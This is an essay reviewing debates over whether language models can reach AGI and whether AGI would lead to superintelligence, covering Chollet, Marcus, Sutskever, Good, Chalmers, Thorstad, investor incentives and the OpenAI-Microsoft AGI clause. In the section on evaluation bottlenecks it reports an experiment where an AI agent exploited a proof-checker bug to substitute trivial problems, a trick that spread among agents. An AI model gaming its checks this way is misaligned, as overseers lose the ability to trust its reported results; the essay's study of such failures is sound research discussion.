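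In *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet says that more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing LLM failures and suggesting better answers. He calls this a game of whack-a-mole because a model can fail again on a corrected prompt if the wording changes slightly. Automatic checks weaken this criticism because they let a model practise on huge numbers of problems without anyone writing corrections, but they don't show that it learns more from each problem.

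When OpenAI's o3 did well on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, he treated it as a real advance in adapting to new tasks, and during 2025 he shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. o3 was a language model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. A change in training method therefore led him to revise his estimate, which fits his view that pretraining alone was not enough but is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs cannot lead to AGI.

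### Unreliable abstraction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, has raised a related objection since the 1990s, that neural networks can fail to learn a general rule from examples that follow it. Suppose a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. It learns to copy 1010 and 0110 perfectly, but given 1111, it outputs 1110. The last digit was always 0 in training, so the part of the network that produces it learned only to output 0. A person would see the rule "copy whatever is there" and apply it to any number.

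Today's models are far larger and are trained on far more varied data, so they rarely fail on anything this simple. Marcus worries that they still rely on resemblance to past examples where they should apply a rule, and that more data only makes unfamiliar cases rarer. Similarly, Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, told the publication Transformer that an LLM is like a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has holes. He doubts that such a system can produce truly new ideas.

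A good practical reply is that a model doesn't have to follow the rule itself, because it can write and run a short program that copies any number exactly. Marcus regards this as support for his view, since he has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He has a point, but the neural network in that combination is still an LLM, so the example hardly supports calling LLMs a dead end.

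Cao's claim about new ideas has more evidence against it. Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results that AI has produced, including a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up under an outside force and faster methods for multiplying matrices. The AI could not have retrieved these from its training data. But mathematics has unusually good automatic checks, so a defender of Cao's view could still look for failures in fields where answers are harder to verify.

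There is also a theoretical reason to expect language models to have trouble with abstraction. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep abstractions out of necessity. A brain can process far more information than it can take in or convey through speech, so people need compact models of the world and of each other. A computer that reads several books in seconds doesn't have these limits, so it has less need for such models. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human text seems to give models many ready-made human abstractions, though they consider it unclear whether that is enough.

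### Poor generalisation compared with people

In late 2025 Ilya Sutskever called the years from 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, and said that it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Sutskever had done as much as anyone to establish scaling. He helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and he co-founded OpenAI.

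Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He imagined one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours, does well and moves on. The second student will probably have the better career. Developers train a model like the first student, but even more intensively, on every contest problem they can find. That makes it less surprising that the model can win contests and still bungle an ordinary bug fix. Sutskever's objection is about how far a skill carries over once a system has learned it, whereas Chollet's is about how quickly the system picks up a new one.

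Adam Marblestone, who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, offers a different explanation of the gap. He told Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what is relevant in the human world, because evolution gave them biases for things like recognising faces. Those biases may not help much in predicting how a protein folds. If he is right, people's advantage comes partly from a better starting point rather than a better learning method, and pretraining could supply some of that starting point. Supporters of scaling can also answer that poor generalisation matters less as training covers more of the tasks people care about. Training on all those tasks is expensive, however, and this approach works worst for jobs that change often.

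Sutskever later clarified that he expected scaling to keep bringing improvements but thought something important would still be missing, which is the modest conclusion.

### An attempted proof of impossibility

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the question mathematically in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by training it on data. They assume she has perfect examples of human behaviour, can use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and needs only a very weak result.

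Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour, and *n* measures how many bits it takes to describe a situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set that a person might show in situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no larger than some limit *K*, such that

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If one behaviour in four is human-like, guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time, and *A* has to do slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. Her method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

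The proof compares this task with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives sample inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some efficient program of limited size predicts every label or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this is intractable.

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
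2. Give it the puzzle's samples, with the inputs as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best.
4. If a perfect program exists, some run will very probably beat chance. If none exists, no run can do so by a noticeable margin.
5. The best score therefore solves the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem. So no such method exists.

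van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only under lenient testing.

The problem is in step 2. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, while the puzzle's samples can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. One such source is a cryptographic hash function, which engineers design to look random. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those samples, so failing on them doesn't prove that it can't learn human behaviour. If the method has to cope with every possible source, the theorem is correct, but it shows only that no method can learn everything, which was already well known.

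Guerzhoy shows that the same argument would rule out tasks that machines already do. The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "labelling the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, and conclude that this is infeasible too, although neural networks have been doing it since 2012. One could even "prove" that no method can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Real learning methods succeed because their inductive biases, or built-in tendencies towards certain kinds of pattern, suit the data.

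To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that some part of it is unlearnable. Carrying out algorithms by hand is a promising candidate, but people usually write down the intermediate steps, and those steps may make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable.

Van Rooij and colleagues are still right about the narrower claim that no theorem makes AGI inevitable, because nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable, as Guerzhoy himself says. Whether a method succeeds depends on how well its biases fit the world, which has to be tested by experiment. Even a repaired proof would concern *human-like* behaviour, whereas several definitions of AGI require only performance. A chess program, for example, can beat a person without playing like one. The proof also covers every learning method, so it would count against LeCun's and Sutton's alternatives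 as much as against LLMs.

### Incomplete recipe or dead end

Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe won't reach human-level AGI, though they give no figures for it. They count reinforcement learning, long reasoning, retrieval and tools as part of that recipe, along with pretraining. They list several possible additions, including continual learning, nearly unlimited context, working memory, and training agents to make robust decisions in interactive environments, and they expect some of these to be necessary. Completely new architectures, or pretraining by reinforcement learning, would count as paradigm shifts, which they think are likely to come if such additions stop producing progress. They therefore accept that the present recipe needs additions but leave open whether AGI requires a paradigm shift.

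In an AAAI survey published in March 2025, before GPT-5 was released, 76 percent of those who answered the question said "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67 percent worked mainly in academia, 19 percent worked mainly in corporate research, and about 20 percent were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent those on robotics, so the 76 percent may describe a self-selected part of the sample.

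The wording is also ambiguous. Someone who expected language models with continual learning to reach AGI could reasonably have answered "unlikely", because adding continual learning goes beyond scaling up a current approach. Some coverage lost this distinction, including The Decoder's article headlined *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, even though the question was about scaling.

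The table sets out what each objection supports.

| Objection | Is the present recipe incomplete? | Are LLMs a dead end? |
|---|---|---|
| No learning after release | Strong support | Only if nobody can add continual learning |
| No model of the physical world | Strong support if AGI includes physical work | Only if video, robots and tools can't fill the gap |
| Slow learning on new problems | Good support | Weak, since a change in training helped |
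| Unreliable abstraction | Some support | Weak, since LLMs can write and run programs |
| Poor generalisation | Good support | Open, since nobody knows the cause |
| Impossibility proof | None as it stands | None as it stands |

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) argues that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale, drawing partly on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions convincingly by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that following rules isn't understanding. But the person's answers are good, so the argument doesn't show that a machine would fail a test of AGI based on what it can do.

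### What the sceptics are building

Investors have put several billion dollars into alternatives to scaling language models, according to Transformer. LeCun's AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to develop world models that predict the effects of actions. World Labs, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion for world models, and Odyssey raised $310 million. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning without imitating human data. Cao's neurosymbolic company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million.

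These sums reflect investors' hopes. Alexandre LeBrun, who runs AMI Labs, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money. Most of the technology is also young, so a few disappointing years would be weak evidence against it. Oliver Cameron, who heads Odyssey, compares current world models to GPT-2, and the first-person video they need is so scarce that startups pay people to film themselves doing laundry.

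A success would mean most if an LLM had failed at the same task with similar compute and an equally serious effort. Unreasonable Labs says that when asked for a strong, light and flexible sheet, its system proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced something similar that looked passable to them. They aren't engineers, but the company would need a result that an LLM can't match in this kind of comparison.

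LeCun could make a convincing case with a robot that learns unfamiliar jobs in unfamiliar buildings from a few hours of practice, if robots built on language models needed far more. Silver's task is harder, because he would need an agent that becomes superhuman without human examples in a field where nobody can write down the rules. AlphaZero could play millions of games because chess has exact rules and a clear winner, which a hospital does not have. Either method would also have to keep improving with scale, or it might remain useful only for narrow tasks.

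It may be hard to tell which side was right, because the large laboratories may adopt whatever works. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, puts the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at roughly 50 percent, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures. If a laboratory reached AGI by adding LeCun's kind of world model to an LLM, he would have been right about what was missing, but the LLM would still be a major part of the system. A new architecture might not settle the argument either, because a network that replaced the transformer but still learned by predicting text would also be a language model.

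## The case that AGI need not lead to superintelligence

Many people expect that if a laboratory builds an AGI, with or without language models, superintelligence will follow almost automatically, because the AGI could do AI research and so build something better than itself. This argument is older than language models, and it relies on an assumption about how large each improvement will be.

### Good's argument and its crucial premise

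The statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind. He thought the machine would be the last invention people would need to make, and he expected it by 2000.

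The first step of Good's argument is nearly right. If people built the machine and it designs better machines than people can, it can design one better than itself. But Good compares the machine with one clever person, whereas large research teams build today's models. A machine that was better than any single engineer at OpenAI might still design worse models than OpenAI does. Good also gives no reason why later improvements should be as large as the early ones.

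The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as numbered premises in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
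3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise also assumes there are no "defeaters", such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system.

Premises 2 and 3 connect AGI to superintelligence. For premise 2, Chalmers argues that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. A modest improvement is enough to exceed human level.

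Premise 3 needs a long series of improvements, and for this Chalmers relies on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*: whenever a system is more intelligent than another, it is better at designing intelligent systems by at least the same proportion. Suppose that each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last. The 49th improvement takes the machines past 100 times the starting level. Now suppose that the gains shrink from 10 percent to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail. The total improvement is then

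1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

In both cases every machine designs a better machine, as Good said, but in the second case capability levels off 21 percent above where it started.

Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is the example of Alan Turing. Chalmers argues that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important. This is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It also concerns the ability to design computers, which many of Turing's equally intelligent contemporaries lacked.

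In a later reply to his critics, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers said that he had no conclusive argument and that the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on this thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" who surpassed all others at teaching could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Teaching people may differ from designing machines, for example because a pupil's brain has a fixed capacity. But the two arguments have the same form, so a defender of Good has to point to some such difference.

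### Thorstad's objections and the replies

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), is the most thorough attack on the growth assumptions. It disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. Thorstad argues that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow for what most authors mean by an intelligence explosion. Superintelligence could arrive without an explosion, however, so someone could accept all his objections and still expect it this century.

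Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of fast growth isn't enough. World population, for example, grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model extrapolated the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. But by 2019, the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

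His next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more money and hired far more people. Replacing the researchers with machines wouldn't remove the problem, since the remaining ideas would still be the harder ones to find.

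Genewein and colleagues use the same eighteenfold figure to argue for the opposite conclusion. Training 18 times as many human scientists takes years, but an AI company could run 18 times as many artificial ones within hours by taking chips from other work. They add that if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the same budget would pay for the larger number after a little over a year. But part of that growth comes from higher spending. Without it, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the wait is nearly two years. The rest of the growth comes from better chips and algorithms, which depend on research that is supposed to be getting harder. AI could therefore offset a large fall in research productivity once, but whether it could keep doing so depends on whether effective compute grows faster than research productivity falls.

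Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a share *p* of some process can go *s* times faster and the rest can't go faster at all, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI did nine-tenths of AI research instantly (*p* = 0.9, with *s* unlimited), but people still had to build power stations and wait for training runs to finish, research would go at most ten times faster. This limit is a good objection to an overnight intelligence explosion but a much weaker one to superintelligence, because research at ten times the present speed would fit a decade of progress into a year. Developers would also have a strong incentive to speed up the remaining tenth.

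Thorstad argues that physical limits will slow growth, because the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly creates heat that is hard to remove, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. This seems right, but such limits would rule out superintelligence only if they lay close to human ability. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the top of what is possible. The absolute limits that Genewein and colleagues list also leave room for superhuman ability. For example, no machine will ever play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games, but a program can still play far better than any person.

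Thorstad's last objection is that faster computers aren't proportionately more intelligent. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

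Whether growth is linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had noted that if intelligence explodes on one scale, there is almost certainly another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't. Thorstad is right that his opponents need to explain what they are measuring, but he needs to do the same for his claim that growth is slow. It may be more useful to ask how soon each generation of AI can produce the next.

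Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it gets more intelligent. He supported this by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. In fact, the effort had grown enormously, which weakens his argument.

Other philosophers have answered Thorstad by defending weaker claims. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for safety, though they think the strong version remains plausible too. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what models can do in ways that matter for safety.

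### Four routes and seven bottlenecks

An intelligence explosion is only one way to get from AGI to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which could operate at the same time and reinforce one another: scaling, new paradigms, collectives of agents, and recursive self-improvement. An argument against one route therefore does not rule out the others.

Scaling means giving an AGI more compute, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that this would be enough to make a single system superintelligent. Current models improve when they reason for longer, but the gains level off fairly quickly. Built-in assumptions that help a system learn can also limit how capable it can become, and more compute doesn't remove those limits. New paradigms could, but Genewein and colleagues consider such breakthroughs nearly impossible to predict. Collectives would combine many AGIs into something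 like a company or a market that is more capable than any member.

For recursive self-improvement, they distinguish three mechanisms, each with a parallel in human history.

- *Genetic* improvement changes the design of the system itself, such as its code or chips. People can barely do this to themselves, whereas an AI could do it quickly.
- *Cultural* improvement saves the results of thinking so that nobody has to repeat the work. A model might write a proof or a software tool that a later model learns from or uses.
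- *Cooperative* improvement comes from specialisation. Einstein couldn't have developed general relativity if he had spent his days farming, however many physics books he owned. Today's groups of agents mostly gain by working in parallel, and it is unclear how much they would gain from specialising.

Good's argument depends on self-improvement, which already exists in weak forms, since AI helps to write research code and design chips. But Genewein and colleagues, even though they take superintelligence seriously, say that the dynamics are "poorly understood" and that there is no historical precedent on which to base a forecast. The process might keep accelerating, peter out or do anything in between.

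They also list seven bottlenecks, with something that might offset each.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow or stop progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Suitable training data runs out | Simulations, and data that AI generates |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips or energy grow too slowly | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Present methods | Pretrained neural networks turn out to be inadequate | New components or a new paradigm |
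| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Artificial researchers |
| Abstraction | AI can't form concepts that people don't already have | Learning from raw data and experiments |
| Evaluation | Nobody can test superhuman ability well enough | AI that helps to write and mark tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or developers hold back | Competition between companies and countries |

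The abstraction and evaluation bottlenecks are the most specific to superintelligence, because a system could reach human level before either mattered much. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the abstraction bottleneck with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. They think such a model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without calculus or a concept of universal gravitation to build on. This is an intuition, and too little writing survives from before Newton to test it at that scale. If it is correct, an AI would have to derive new concepts from raw observations and test them against the physical world. The speed of experiments would then limit its progress, although a large enough group of AIs might still be superhuman.

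Evaluation is a more practical problem, because a self-improving system needs a reliable way to identify which changes are improvements. If its tests are too easy, every version gets full marks, and if they contain errors, the versions that exploit those errors score best. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Better tests or enforcement might have returned the group to real mathematics, but human supervisors would find it harder to check a group far more capable than they are.

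Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be a deliberate decision to hold back. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government wouldn't try to prevent advanced AI, since that would only make it more likely that another country got there first. Such a decision could prevent superintelligence, but it wouldn't be evidence about whether AGI could produce it.

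### Whether many human-level workers make a superintelligence

The case for collectives is the simplest of the four, because it doesn't require anyone to build a more intelligent system. To meet the definition of superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues use, a machine might have to do in one year the work that 50,000 experts do in ten, which is 500,000 years of labour. Half a million copies of an AGI running at human speed would supply that many hours in a year, and so would 5,000 copies running 100 times faster.

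Those numbers aren't outlandish. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a company that could afford 1,000 copies could run 625,000 two years later. The copies could also share what they learned much faster than people can. An AGI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee, and so would need fewer layers of management.

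Chalmers makes a similar argument about speed. He imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years with hundreds of geniuses. Even if it were no more intelligent than those geniuses, he thinks it would be as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not a mouse. But it would have to think about 158 million times faster than they did. Faster thinking would have helped with the physics and the planning, but much of the project consisted of building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, which would still have taken time.

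Many hours of work also don't add up to expertise. Genewein and colleagues define AGI by the median person, and half a million people of median ability couldn't do the work of a physics department. The argument is much stronger if the first AGI is already superhuman at many things, as they expect, but it then depends on those abilities as well as on the number of copies.

It is unclear whether many copies of one system would achieve as much as the same number of different people. In an online discussion of his paper with Davidson, Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine a talented AI researcher called Ava and a machine that can duplicate her. A company that keeps hiring engineers eventually has to take weaker ones, while every new Ava is as good as the first. The copies would begin with the same ideas and training, but they could retrain and develop new ideas. One reader replied that a few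 extra Avas would help, but a company made up entirely of Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with shared blind spots. Both points are reasonable, but the example assumes that the copies can retrain as a human can. A model that can't learn after release would be a poorer candidate for duplication.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that the main question may be which tasks groups of AGIs can do. Looking for software flaws is a good candidate, because thousands of agents can search different parts of a program and check what they find. Developing a theory may be less suitable if each step depends on the one before, and testing a drug requires waiting to see how it affects patients. A group of AGIs could therefore far exceed humans at some kinds of work without meeting Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all tasks.

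### Slow effects and slow progress

Some critics accept that AI will become extremely capable but expect it to change the world slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of its effects will depend on people and organisations, which take time to change. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out how to make trials faster, and criticise those who treat the delay as the end of the discussion.

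Slow social change is not evidence against superintelligence. If a machine designed a cure for Alzheimer's disease in an afternoon and the trials took eight years, patients would have to wait for the medicine, but the machine would be no less intelligent. Slow change could still make superintelligence arrive later, because if hospitals and offices adopt AI slowly, AI companies earn less and have less to spend on the next generation of models.

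Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which bears on whether AGI would lead to superintelligence. When they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

Chalmers had allowed for something like this chasm. His argument also applies to abilities narrower than general intelligence, such as programming, if better programmers can build still better ones. But an explosion in programming ability would improve other abilities only if they were closely enough connected to it. If judgement about which research questions are worth asking didn't improve too, the result might be a system that programmed extremely well but still depended on people for its ideas.

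In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) broadly sympathises with the sceptics but thinks their arguments prove less than they may seem to. He divides the view that superintelligence is imminent into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Each combines a claim about the direction of change with one about its speed and scale. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual than believers expect.

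Williams adds that the sceptics' record should make them cautious. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with a proven record gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. This is only one prediction, about an ability that was easy to test, so it is better evidence about benchmarks than about open-ended research.

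His distinction fits most of Thorstad's objections. Harder research, bottlenecks and physical limits all slow progress, but none is a reason to think AI will stop at human level. Scale matters more to this question than Williams's title might suggest, though, because superintelligence is defined by how far a system exceeds people. In Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, every generation of machines is better than the last, so the believers are right about the direction. But the machines never get more than 21 percent beyond their starting point, which is far less than the gap between a person and a mouse.

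## The case that the path is a commercial story

Some critics ask why so many people expect language models to become superintelligent. They argue that the promise of AGI attracts investment, wins political favour and excuses present harms, and that these benefits explain its popularity better than the evidence does.

### What the critics claim

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wrote in *The AGI Mythology* (2025) that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people aren't set up to coordinate a solution to climate change, so AGI is the best hope and more data centres are necessary. AI Now objects that earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to show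 how the fix would work, whereas nobody explains how AGI would solve the problem.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why the promise of AGI has lasted so long. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product or breakthrough and fades when it disappoints. *Deep hype* is the promise of transforming civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check it now and investors have no obvious moment to give up. A company that promises better insulin can fail visibly, whereas one that promises AGI can revise what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will come and how it will make money.

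The critics differ on whether the people making these promises believe them. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) finds magical thinking, a search for hidden truths and a longing for transcendence in the belief in AGI. This describes sincere believers, though Heaven also thinks the belief serves technology companies' financial interests. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O’Sullivan is much harsher, calling the executives' warnings and forecasts "politics masked as predictions".

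O'Sullivan's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to fire the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the motive was always profit, never saving humanity. The episode shows that investors and staff could overpower a board whose job was to restrain the company. It is weaker evidence about what anyone believed, and the board members themselves had acted against the company's commercial interest.

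The path could be a commercial story even if no one is lying. Suppose 1,000 founders honestly estimate their chance of building AGI within ten years, and their answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. If investors fund the 50 most confident, the average estimate among funded founders will be about 97.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for the whole group. The public mostly hears from the funded founders. This version of the critique is harder to refute than O'Sullivan's, because evidence that company leaders are sincere doesn't count against it.

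### What happened when a contract depended on AGI

Critics most often cite an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them. As evidence, it cites the two companies' leaked definition, which was based on $100 billion of profit.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI intended to license only some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, so the companies needed a way to decide when AGI had arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the wording of the AGI clause from then until the clause disappeared.

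| Date | How the companies would know that AGI had arrived | What would change for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The announcement gave no test | OpenAI's licence would not cover AGI |
| 2023 | OpenAI has systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total | It would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | It would lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but keep a licence to models until 2032 |
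| April 2026 | No test needed | Nothing, since fixed dates replace AGI |

The 2023 entry comes from documents that The Information reported on in December 2024. The $100 billion was the most that the early investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. In effect, Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could deliver the return it had promised, which is a fairly ordinary thing for an investor to want. The clause suggests that the definition in OpenAI's Charter was too vague to settle a dispute. It doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI thought intelligence consisted of profit.

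OpenAI (2025) announced the expert panel without saying what definition the panel would apply. As late as February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on Microsoft's blog that OpenAI's new investments did not change their partnership. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced, without mentioning AGI, that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from that phrase that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

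While it lasted, OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so the clause didn't simply reward hype. *Pathways to AGI* argues that a threshold like this may reward postponement and ambiguity even when the technology hasn't changed. It also mentions that Elon Musk, who had his own interest in the matter because he runs a rival AI company, claimed in court filings against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two later versions were already a form of AGI.

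Two well-informed companies with a great deal of money at stake replaced the word "AGI" first with a sum, then with a panel, and finally with dates. This is good evidence for the critics' claim that the goal is vague, but hardly evidence that very capable machines aren't coming. Companies that expected AGI soon would have had even more reason to remove a clause that could start a lawsuit.

AGI may still matter in another contract. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $15 billion immediately and $35 billion more when certain conditions were met. The Information had reported that the second payment could depend on a stock market listing or an AGI milestone, but Reuters could not verify this, according to The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. Amazon's securities filings, examined by GeekWire, confirm that a listing can force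 Amazon to pay. They also name a second trigger, a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition is blacked out. If that definition includes AGI, OpenAI has a strong incentive to say that AGI has arrived.

### Who supplies the money

Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon's investment was part of a $110 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it filed confidentially for a stock market listing later in the year, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In April 2025, it had been valued at $300 billion in a funding round that Belsunces Gonçalves describes as the largest by any private technology startup until then.

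Several of the largest investors are also OpenAI's suppliers, so these figures may not measure how strongly investors believe in AGI. OpenAI agreed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's computing services over eight years, on top of an earlier $38 billion deal. The October 2025 agreement left Microsoft with about 27 percent of OpenAI and committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The chipmaker Nvidia put $30 billion into the same round as Amazon. All three can profit from OpenAI's spending for years, whether or not it builds AGI.

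Supplier money is therefore weaker evidence of belief in AGI than its size suggests. A cloud company could make the same investment just to gain a very large customer, so supporters can't treat all of the money as an informed bet that the path is real, nor can critics assume that the story of AGI attracted it.

### How the promise keeps the spending going

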